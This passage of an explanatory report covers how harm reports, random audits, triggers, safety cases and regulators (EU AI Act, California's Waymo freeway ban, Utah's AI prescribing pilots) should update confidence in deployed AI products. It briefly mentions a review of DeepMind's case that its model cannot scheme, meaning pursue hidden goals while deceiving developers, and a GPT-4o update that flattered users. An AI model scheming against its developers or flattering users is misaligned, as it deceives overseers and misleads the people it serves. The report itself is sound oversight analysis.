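Dai and colleagues first ran their tests on reports of myocarditis (heart inflammation) after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order VAERS received them. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β set to 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, by 23 March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Raising β to 3 delayed the flag for young men only slightly, to 5 April, after 80 reports. Studies confirmed only later that young men were the worst-affected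 group.

How quickly the betting test flagged a group depended partly on the order in which reports arrived. When the researchers shuffled all the reports 100 times, the test flagged a group within the first 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles. A simpler test that tracks each group's share of the reports needed only 34 reports in their actual order, but its limit on false alarms is approximate and less reliable with so few reports.

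The researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. An analyst in early 2021 would have needed another reason to choose it, such as the case studies doctors were publishing. The researchers set β at 2 by assuming that, in every group, people without myocarditis reported it at no more than twice the average rate for everyone vaccinated. Under that assumption, an alarm shows only that at least some of the group really had myocarditis. To conclude that young men faced a higher risk than others, an analyst needs the β/b result. If b was at most 1.25, for example, their relative risk was at least 1.6.

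The mortgage experiment allowed a harder test, because the researchers knew the true rates of harm. They took about 183,000 applications that three large US lenders had refused in 2019, and counted a refusal as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. No reporting system existed, so they simulated reports in three ways, then checked whether the first of 115 groups to be flagged really had a higher risk of harm. The table gives averages for the betting test over 100 runs.

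| Who sends reports | Largest true b for any group | Reports before alarm (β = 1.2) | Flagged group's true relative risk | Reports before alarm (β = 1.8) | Flagged group's true relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with low debts | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused a loan | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with high debts | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

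In each case the test identified groups at much higher risk than average, even where most reports came from people who did not meet the definition of harm. With a higher β, the test found somewhat worse-affected groups but needed 11 to 26 times as many reports. Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low β and then raising it, which their method allows on the same data.

However, these results are better than the β/b formula guarantees. With β at 1.8 and b as high as 2.7, the guaranteed relative risk is only 0.67, so a group with below-average risk could have set off the alarm. To guarantee a relative risk of 1.2 in that case, the researchers would have needed a β of 3.24. The danger of flagging groups with little or no extra risk is real. When most reports came from applicants with high debts and β was 1.6, the groups flagged by the faster approximate test had an average relative risk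 of only 1.05.

A refusal despite low debts is also an imperfect measure of unfair treatment, because the lender may have had another reason, such as missed payments. The test can identify the group that lenders refuse most often despite low debts, but an investigator still has to find out why.

### What the method takes for granted

The limit on false alarms applies to a group's share of the reports. Whether a large share reflects harm depends on b, which nobody can calculate from the reports alone. The evidence on patients suggests that education and income affect who reports. Among doctors, 55 of the 470 who used Abridge wrote all the comments. A limit of 1.25 would be hard to defend in either setting.

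The gap can be much wider when journalists decide what to record. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, acknowledges that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any other company in its sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. A factor of 1.25 would be far too small to correct for such differences in coverage.

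Analysts can at least state how large b would have to be to explain a result away. A group over-represented by a factor of 1.75 could have an average risk if its members sent 1.75 times as many reports per harm as the average for all users, which is plausible for many groups. If the factor were 10, eagerness to report would be a much less likely explanation.

Comparing these reports with unrelated complaints can also help. If a group sends 1.75 times its share of reports about wrong medical advice, the company can check whether it also sends more than its share of billing complaints. A similar excess would suggest that its members simply complain more. The comparison is imperfect, because people who readily report a wrong charge may be less willing to report something embarrassing.

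The analyst also has to know what share of users belongs to each group. Suppose the group makes up 28% of users, not 20%. Its 35% of reports is then 1.25 times its share of users, and with b at 1.25 the method no longer shows an above-average risk. Even in the vaccine study, government data gave vaccination rates by age and by sex but not for the two together, so Dai and colleagues had to estimate the combined shares. A chatbot company may not know its users' ages. The shares can also shift as a product spreads, although the test can account for this if someone tracks the change.

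A group's share of users may differ from its share of conversations. If the 20% of users who send 35% of the reports also have 35% of the conversations, they face more harm per person but no more per conversation. The company might respond by helping heavy users, but it would have no reason to think the product works differently for them.

The basic version of the test also assumes that reports are independent. A campaign of 60 similar complaints, or one person who writes 60 times, could set off an alarm that would be justified if the reports described 60 separate experiences. So analysts should link duplicate reports before running the test. Dai and colleagues note that other tests can relax the independence assumption.

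The assumptions are easier to meet when each group consists of the users of one version of a product. Dai and colleagues mention that a group could consist of everyone who received the same batch of a medicine. An AI company could test whether the users of one version send a larger share of the reports than their share of all users. It can count exactly how many people used each version from its logs, and if it assigned versions at random without telling users, one version's users have little reason to be more willing to report than another's. A new version might still affect b by making errors easier to notice, for example by citing sources that users can check.

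### What silence shows

A company may point out that people have used its product a million times without reporting a harm. If people report every harm, this is strong evidence that harm is rare. If the true rate were 3 harms per million uses, a million uses would produce no harms only about 5% of the time, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that.

If people report only 5% of harms, receiving no reports is much weaker evidence of safety. A million uses without a report then provide only as much information as 50,000 uses with complete reporting, and the upper bound on the harm rate rises from 3 to 60 per million uses. In general, when there are no reports, the bound is 3 divided by the product of the number of uses and the reporting rate.

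| Share of harms that people report | 95% upper bound on harm after a million uses with no report |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 per million |
| 18% | 17 per million |
| 6% | 50 per million |
| 5% | 60 per million |
| 2% | 150 per million |

The 6% row corresponds to the median of the studies in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, and the 18% and 2% rows correspond to the ends of the middle half. The bounds are upper limits, not estimates of actual harm, which could be zero. But a product with 10 million uses a day and a bound of 60 per million could be harming up to 600 people a day without contradicting the evidence.

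The estimate should count only the uses in which the harm could have occurred. If only 10,000 of the million conversations concerned medicines, the absence of reports is weak evidence that advice on medicines is safe. With 5% of harms reported, the upper bound on the rate of harm in those conversations is 0.6%, or about one in 170.

The calculation also assumes that the reporting rate is above zero. If users can't recognise a harm, such as a false belief that a chatbot has encouraged, a lack of reports may provide no information. A company can check that its reporting channel works using a fault that its logs record automatically. If 1,000 sessions crashed and 12 users reported it, about 1.2% of crashes led to a report. People probably report crashes more often than harms they don't notice, so the company should assume a lower rate for those harms.

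### What a random audit adds

A reporting rate compares reports with harms, so someone has to count the harms without relying on reports. Suppose a hospital has used an AI scribe for 50,000 consultations. Reviewers choose 500 at random, compare each note with a recording and find five notes with a serious medication error. The estimated error rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 2.3%. Across all 50,000 consultations, that is about 500 notes with a serious medication error, and plausibly between 160 and 1,160.

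If the hospital's doctors correctly reported 25 medication errors over the same period, they reported about 5% of all such errors, though the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 15%. If they report 40 errors over the next 50,000 consultations and their reporting habits have not changed, the best estimate is that 800 occurred. The hospital should repeat the audit from time to time to check whether those habits have changed.

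A more precise estimate would take a lot of reviewing. If reviewers examined 2,000 consultations and again found errors in 1%, the interval would narrow to between 0.6% and 1.5%. They could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from consultations that involve a change of dose, as long as they record each consultation's chance of being selected and weight the results accordingly.

The reviewers' own mistakes matter when harm is rare. If they wrongly flag one in every 100 correct notes, they will report about five errors in 500 notes that have none. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent error. Missed errors are harder to correct, because nobody looks again at notes that seemed fine.

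The audit of American hospital patients used a two-stage version of this process. According to HHS OIG, nurses first searched the records of the 770 patients for clues such as a fall, and doctors then examined the records the nurses had flagged. The doctors also examined the records of every patient who returned to hospital within 30 days, whether or not a nurse had found a clue. This caught some harms that the first stage would have missed, but the audit would still miss a harmed patient whose records contained no clue and who did not return in that time.

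The doctors also judged that 43% of the harm events were preventable. Incident reports could not have given a reliable figure, because staff often left out events they did not regard as harm. Reviewers of an AI product could similarly record whether it caused an error or failed to prevent one.

An audit can in principle also measure b by comparing reports with harms in each group, but this takes a very large sample. If reviewers find five errors in 500 uses by one group and five in 500 by another, the ratio between the groups' error rates could plausibly be anything from 0.3 to 3.4. To estimate the ratio to within about 25%, they would need about 150 errors in each group, which at a 1% error rate means examining about 15,000 uses per group. A company that had done this would already know which group suffered more harm, but it could then use the reports to track the same groups between audits.

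### Designing for the people who report

An organisation can design its reporting system with people's reporting habits in mind instead of correcting for them afterwards. In a workshop paper on aggregated individual reporting, Dai and colleagues divide this into two problems: rewarding people in a way that encourages accurate and useful reports, and drawing reliable conclusions from the reports of people who chose to take part. They offer a general model and some simple examples, and describe the work as in progress.

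Paying people for every report would attract invented ones, but paying only for reports that staff can confirm would discourage people who are unsure what happened, even though their evidence may be the first sign of a new hazard. A small payment for any complete, good-faith report might avoid both problems if staff check a random sample for fraud.

The research on patients and doctors suggests two easier ways to improve reporting. The form could state that people don't need to be certain of the cause, and the company could tell people what happened to their reports. Either change may raise the reporting rate, so someone who compares the counts before and after could mistake the extra reports for an increase in harm.

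A company can avoid that mistake by giving the new form to a random half of its users. Suppose 50,000 people with the old form send 20 reports and 50,000 with the new form send 60. Both halves use the same product and should suffer about the same amount of harm, so the new form has roughly tripled the number of reports per harm. Analysts can then adjust the older counts before comparing them with new ones. They should also check a sample of reports from each half, because some of the extra reports may be mistaken.

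The company could also ask a random sample of users, some weeks after a conversation, whether they acted on the advice and what happened. This reaches people who would never file a report, though many won't answer. If 600 of 2,000 people reply, the company knows that 1,400 did not, whereas in an ordinary reporting system it can't know how many people stayed silent. It could then phone some of the 1,400 to find out whether their experiences differed.

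## When reports should change a safety assessment or certificate

Even a good estimate of harm has to be compared with the claims in a product's safety assessment before it can lead to a change. A safety case makes this easier because an assessor can find the claim that a group of reports contradicts, then decide whether to keep, narrow or withdraw it.

### Tracing one signal

Suppose the pharmacy chain with the chat assistant has a safety case. Its main claim is that the assistant is safe enough to answer customers' questions about non-prescription medicines, and three narrower claims support it:

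- The assistant gives unsafe advice about drug interactions in no more than one in 1,000 relevant conversations.
- It refers customers to a pharmacist when they describe an emergency.
- The supplier's updates to the model do not make either behaviour worse.

In one month the pharmacy receives six customer reports of dangerous advice, all about blood thinners. The reports are relevant to the first claim, and also to the third if the problem began after an update. An investigator asks the version those customers used 300 questions about blood thinners and gets 12 unsafe answers, or 4%. The investigator also asks 3,000 questions about other medicines and gets no unsafe answers, which gives 95% confidence that the rate of unsafe answers for those medicines is no higher than one in 1,000. The first claim is therefore false for blood thinners but still defensible for the other medicines.

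Other findings would have led to other decisions.

| What the investigator finds | What happens to the claim | What happens to the product |
|---|---|---|
| The advice was sound and the harm had another cause | Kept | No change, but the pharmacy records the finding |
| The cause is still unclear and the harm could be serious | Kept provisionally | A warning to customers and pharmacists |
| Unsafe answers about blood thinners only | Narrowed to exclude them | A restriction: the assistant sends these questions to a pharmacist |
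| Unsafe answers only since the supplier's last update | Withdrawn for the new version | A rollback to the earlier version |
| Unsafe answers about many medicines in every version | Withdrawn | A recall: the pharmacy shuts the assistant down and contacts customers who received the advice |

The pharmacy should also find out why its pre-release tests missed the problem. If they included no questions about blood thinners, they may also have left out other common medicines, and every claim that relies on those tests becomes weaker.

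The pharmacy needs new evidence before it lifts the restriction. A repaired version that safely answers 3,000 questions about blood thinners would be much better evidence than a fall in complaints. The pharmacy can't rely on that fall, because an assistant that no longer answers such questions will draw no complaints about its answers to them.

### Indicators tied to claims

Reports often arrive after the harm has happened, so engineers also look for earlier signs that a claim in the safety case is failing. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether such a claim still holds. For a system that detects people, an ordinary performance measure would be the share of people it detects, while a safety performance indicator could count how many video frames in a row the system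 misses someone and raise an alarm after five.

A system can do well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. It could detect people in 99% of frames and still miss one person for several frames in a row, which might be long enough for a machine to injure them. After an alarm, engineers look for the cause and update the system.

An indicator needs a way to recognise a failure, such as a second sensor. The pharmacy could use software to find conversations that mention both a blood thinner and a painkiller, and a pharmacist could check 50 of them each week. Customers' reports would also help by showing which other combinations of medicines to include.

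### Safety cases designed for updating

A safety case can go out of date when a supplier changes the underlying model, or when developers discover capabilities or faults that were not on the original list of hazards. To keep safety cases current, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposes three connected software tools. One would build the safety case and revise it after each new test or design change. Another would help outside assessors check that the evidence is genuine and complete. A third would store the approved versions so that assessors could trace changes. The paper also proposes linking claims in the safety case to live measurements similar to safety performance indicators.

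Current practice falls short of this. According to the paper, existing safety cases tend to address isolated problems and rarely capture the repeated testing through which developers learn what a model can do and how it fails. Companies may do more in private than published work describes.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a similar gap in Google DeepMind's argument that its model was unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden goals while deceiving its developers. The reviewers found no clear description of the system or of how its controls would work in use. They recommended that developers record unusual behaviour, near misses and changes in test results, and use these records to update the list of hazards and the estimate of remaining risk.

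The car industry has a long history of inspections, but Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the safety assessment of automated vehicles in service as still "conceptual, not yet operational". Periodic inspections do not suit cars whose software changes from one inspection to the next, so an EU-funded project called CERTAIN is designing a monitoring system.

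### How far a cluster of reports should lower confidence

Before any tests are complete, the pharmacy has to decide how seriously to take its six reports. Suppose its assessors were 95% sure of the claim about drug interactions. That is the same as odds of 19 to 1 that the claim is true. They judge that a cluster like this would appear in 20% of months if the claim were false and in 5% if it were true, so it is four times as likely if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, tells them to divide the odds by four:

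19 ÷ 4 = 4.75, or a probability of 4.75 ÷ 5.75 = 83%

Now suppose a television programme about dangerous drug interactions aired that month. Viewers might send a cluster of reports even if the claim were true, so the cluster might be only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The odds then fall to 12.7 to 1, and the assessors should still be 93% sure that the claim is true.

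The result also depends on how sure they were to begin with.

| Belief before the reports | After a cluster four times as likely if the claim is false | After a cluster 1.5 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 73% |
| 95% | 83% | 93% |
| 99% | 96% | 99% |

A company that starts out too confident in its product's safety will barely react to reports that ought to worry it. Assessors can guard against this by writing down, before release, how safe they think the product is and why.

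A month without a cluster of reports raises confidence in the claim much less than a cluster lowers it. With the same figures, such a month has a probability of 95% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false, so it raises confidence from 95% to about 96%.

Nobody knows the factors of 4 and 1.5 precisely. Assessors could estimate them from earlier clusters by checking how many reflected a real fault and how many followed publicity. They should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. A second, independent cluster with a factor of 4 would lower the belief from 83% to 54%, but six more reports prompted by the same television programme would hardly lower it.

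Whether to restrict the assistant depends on how bad each mistake would be, as well as on the 83% belief. If leaving a dangerous assistant unrestricted for a month would be ten times as bad as restricting a safe one, the pharmacy should restrict the assistant whenever the chance that the claim is false exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. The first cluster leaves a 17% chance, which justifies a restriction during the investigation. The cluster that followed the broadcast leaves a 7% chance, so the pharmacy should investigate but need not restrict the assistant yet.

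### Setting triggers

A company can make some of these decisions in advance by setting triggers. A low trigger causes many false alarms, which staff may stop taking seriously, while a high one lets a real fault continue for longer.

Suppose the pharmacy normally receives an average of five reports of wrong advice a week, and a fault doubles that to ten. The table shows how three possible triggers would perform if the reports arrived independently.

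| Reports in a week that set off the trigger | False alarms when nothing is wrong | Average time to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | About 7 a year | 1.3 weeks |
| 10 or more | Between 1 and 2 a year | 1.8 weeks |
| 13 or more | About 1 in 10 years | 4.8 weeks |

Raising the trigger from 10 to 13 nearly eliminates false alarms but delays detection by three weeks. If the fault puts two people in hospital each week, it would put six more there during the delay.

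The pharmacy can use more than one trigger. Eight reports in a week could require a pharmacist to read them all within two days, which wastes little effort if the alarm is false. Thirteen could require the pharmacy to stop the assistant from answering that kind of question until the investigation ends. A single credible report of a death or hospital admission should lead to an immediate review. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents cover only the most serious events, so a company needs its own triggers for less serious ones.

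The trigger should also account for usage. If the number of conversations doubles, ten reports a week may be normal. A trigger based only on complaints gives the company a reason to make complaining harder, so an unexpected fall in reports should prompt a check of the reporting channel.

A useful trigger names the person who must act, the deadline and the minimum response. This makes it harder for a company to set a warning aside because users like the product, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

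### When an EU certificate has to change

Some products also have a certificate that an outside body can change. Under the EU's AI Act, independent organisations approved by a national authority, called notified bodies, will assess certain high-risk systems and issue certificates for them.

After a "substantial modification", Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, the provider can describe in advance the changes it expects, and these do not need a new assessment. For example, the provider of a tool for detecting strokes could keep retraining it on new brain scans under the original assessment if it had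 planned to do so, but would need a new assessment to sell the tool for finding tumours.

If a notified body has certified the system's design, the provider must tell that body about any change that could affect compliance. The body then decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate.

Reports are more likely to matter under Article 44. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons, and the provider can appeal. Certificates also expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the notified body must reassess the system before extending them.

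A notified body can withdraw a certificate only after establishing that the system no longer meets the requirements. A cluster of complaints can give it a reason to investigate, but is not enough for withdrawal. The notified body may depend on the provider or a regulator to pass complaints on, because complaints usually reach them first.

National authorities have separate powers over the product itself. Under Article 79, an authority can order a provider to correct a dangerous system that breaks the rules, withdraw it from sale or recall it. If the provider does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system. Article 82 also lets an authority demand action on a system that complies with the Act but still poses a risk, so an authority can act even when the system has a valid certificate.

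The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so these provisions will have little practical effect before December 2027. A separate EU law, the Machinery Regulation, will apply sooner. Locherer and colleagues explain that from 20 January 2027 it will require a notified body to assess safety components that use machine learning. The body may examine a sample product, the maker's quality system or each individual unit. Locherer and colleagues also cite a warning that there may be too few notified bodies for AI, which would make frequent reassessment difficult.

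### Products with no certificate

Most AI products that people use every day have no safety certificate to suspend.

| Product | Who assesses it before release | What an authority can later restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning safety component for machinery in the EU, from January 2027 | Notified body | The certificate and the product |
| Hiring or loan software in the EU, from December 2027 | The provider itself | The product |
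| General chatbot | The company | No certificate, though general consumer law still applies |
| Frontier model in the EU | The company, under its own framework | The model, through the Commission's powers |
| AI scribe that only drafts notes in the UK | The supplier and the hospital | No medical device certificate |
| Driverless cars in California | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | The permit |

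Although the AI Act treats hiring and loan software as high-risk, it lets providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A rejected job applicant's complaint can lead an authority to examine the software, but there is no independent certificate to withdraw.

### What AI companies' frameworks commit them to

For frontier models, the nearest equivalent to a certificate is often the company's own safety framework, a published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

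The criteria require a company to decide in advance how much risk it will accept. It should then choose measurable signs of danger, such as a score on a test of dangerous abilities, and link each to a measure of how well its safeguards work. If a danger measure rises above its threshold while the linked safeguard measure is below its own, the company should pause development or release. These thresholds would work like the pharmacy's triggers.

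The frameworks fell well short of this. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without defining how to measure them. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause. Most also scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already listed, the task for which users' reports are most useful.

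Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises, so low scores don't prove that the companies behaved carelessly. But outsiders can't hold a company to a commitment it never made. In California, SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, and a vague framework is harder to violate.

A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, so most could improve by adopting what their competitors already do. Some companies weakened their commitments when they revised them, without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies record and explain such changes so that outsiders can tell whether there was a good reason for them.

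The scores describe the 2025 frameworks, and later revisions have strengthened some parts and weakened others. Anthropic's February 2026 version introduced public risk reports every three to six months, which give the company regular occasions to reconsider its assessment, but it also loosened an earlier commitment to pause development if safeguards were not ready.

### California restricts Waymo

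In November 2026 California showed how an authority can respond to events on the road without withdrawing a whole permit. A company needs approval from the California DMV to deploy driverless cars on public roads, and the DMV's regulations require a separate application to change the conditions in which the cars operate. The DMV could therefore restrict those conditions rather than the entire service.

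Waymo paused freeway rides in May after its cars drove into active construction zones. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company filed a federal recall report in June describing more than a dozen such incursions, and resumed freeway service later in the year. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of the encounter spread widely.

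On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the repeated incursions posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV noted that the incursions had continued despite its earlier restrictions and Waymo's corrective action.

Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that the episodes were largely isolated. It has also said that its cars have 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers. That figure may well be right, but it covers all of Waymo's driverless driving, and only a small part of that is near road crews. A car could be safer than a human driver on average and still be unacceptably dangerous to construction workers.

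The three cars on Route 101 are weaker evidence than three separate incidents would be, since they probably ran similar software and met the same closure. The incursions also happened again after a fix, which is stronger evidence. A safety case for freeway driving would have relied on that fix, and the November events gave the DMV good reason to doubt it.

The DMV acted without waiting for an injury, and it did not restrict Waymo's service on city streets. Waymo then extended the freeway pause beyond California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Extending the pause to those cities was a reasonable precaution if the cars there use the same software as the cars in California.

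To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not set a date for a decision. While Waymo's driverless cars are off the freeways, a low number of new incidents will not help its case, so it will have to rely on simulations, closed tracks and tests with a person at the wheel.

California also reviews safety documents when a service expands. In August 2026, the state's Public Utilities Commission ruled on an updated passenger safety plan that Waymo had submitted for a larger service area and a new vehicle, the Ojai (CPUC, 2026). The commission considered responses from outside parties in its review. Automotive Fleet reports that the DMV's new regulations require companies to report more data and allow the DMV to restrict or suspend a permit if a car enters an area that officials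 have closed during an emergency.

### Utah loosens physicians' review

Utah is letting Nolla Health reduce human supervision of an AI system as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 the company began a one-year pilot in which the system prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages.

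| Stage | What a physician reviews | Upper limit on the error rate if the review finds no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription, before the patient receives it | About 3% |
| Next stage, covering 500 patients | Prescriptions already issued, every day | About 0.6% |
| Remainder of the pilot | A sample of prescriptions, every week | Depends on the size of the sample |

The limits have 95% confidence and are calculated the same way as for a product with no reported harms. They are much more reliable here because a physician looks for errors instead of waiting for complaints. The 0.6% figure depends on the physician reviewing every prescription in the second stage.

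A perfect record may be unlikely. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. If they disagree with 4% of recommendations in the pilot, the chance of no disagreements among 100 patients is below 2%. Four real errors among the first 100 patients would raise the upper limit on the error rate from 3% to about 9%. But many disagreements will be between two acceptable treatments, so the reviewers need to decide beforehand what counts as an error.

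Physicians' review can also miss problems. A physician who sees the AI system's recommendation first may be inclined to accept it, and neither the physician nor the system can detect a skin reaction that develops two weeks later. Nolla could contact patients after treatment to find these delayed reactions.

An error rate of 3% may be tolerable for acne cream, where most mistakes cause irritation or delay, but it would be far too high for a drug that can stop the heart. The state accepted weaker evidence for Nolla's pilot because the pilot excludes severe acne and oral medicines, where mistakes would do more damage.

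The number of patients is only part of the test. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, AI systems in its medical pilots ordinarily have to reach a set rate of agreement with clinicians before supervision loosens. A company that misses a benchmark cannot advance. The office audits companies' monthly reports, using patients' first-hand accounts to inform the audits, and can end a pilot at any time.

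The office has already changed the conditions of another pilot, in which Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. At first, supervision could loosen after 250 prescriptions in total, but the office now requires 250 in each group of medicines. If there were ten equal groups, the original rule would have allowed looser supervision after only 25 prescriptions in each. Even if none of those 25 had an error, the group's true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 12%, compared with 1.2% under the new rule. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

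In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). One of the board's main concerns was that the AI system would authorise refills independently. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) replied that it would involve the board more in vetting and supervising pilots. The board's letter did not stop the pilot, but it shows that professionals can challenge a safety assessment before patients report harm.

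Nolla's permission is much weaker than a certificate. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) exempts the company from certain state rules for 12 months but explicitly does not endorse its product. Nolla cannot change its approved plan unless all parties agree in writing. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot also raises questions under federal law, such as whether the system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

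California restricted Waymo after it had driven millions of miles, while Nolla may advance to looser supervision after 100 patients. The two decisions concern different risks. A car that enters a construction zone can kill someone within seconds, whereas a physician reviews Nolla's prescriptions and can correct many mistakes. Utah set its conditions for loosening supervision before the evidence arrived. California's DMV has described what Waymo must demonstrate but has not published a comparable number, so outsiders will find it harder to judge whether a decision to let Waymo back on freeways is justified.

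### Whether a certificate should stay fixed

Companies and their customers have good reasons to want a certificate that lasts. A hospital that buys a certified device trains its staff and plans its budget around the device. If the certificate could change after every cluster of complaints, the hospital could not rely on it, and the manufacturer's competitors might organise complaints to get it suspended. Frequent reassessment also costs money, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

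A fixed certificate can become outdated because the product may change. If a supplier replaces the model inside a certified product, the certificate describes a system that nobody uses any more, and any confidence customers have in the product's safety has no basis. The users or their circumstances may also change, even if the software doesn't.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, favour continuing evaluation over a series of inspections that follow failures. They developed a method for outside assessors that covers how an organisation built a system and how well it works. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The method uncovered specific problems in both systems, but such a small trial can't show whether continuing assessment prevents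 more harm than occasional inspection.

The objection is strongest when certificates can be revised without rules. A certificate can be open to change and still offer some certainty if it specifies the version it covers, the changes the maker may make without a new assessment, and the triggers for a review. The hospital would then know in advance what could lead to a suspension. The AI Act already treats planned changes partly in this way, though it does not require numerical triggers based on reports.

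Authorities can also limit the disruption by restricting only the use that has become doubtful, as California did with freeways. They can require stronger evidence to withdraw a certificate than to open a review, so that a burst of publicity or an organised campaign leads to a review but not directly to a ban. If the danger is immediate, a temporary restriction can protect people during the review, provided the authority sets a deadline for lifting, extending or replacing the restriction.
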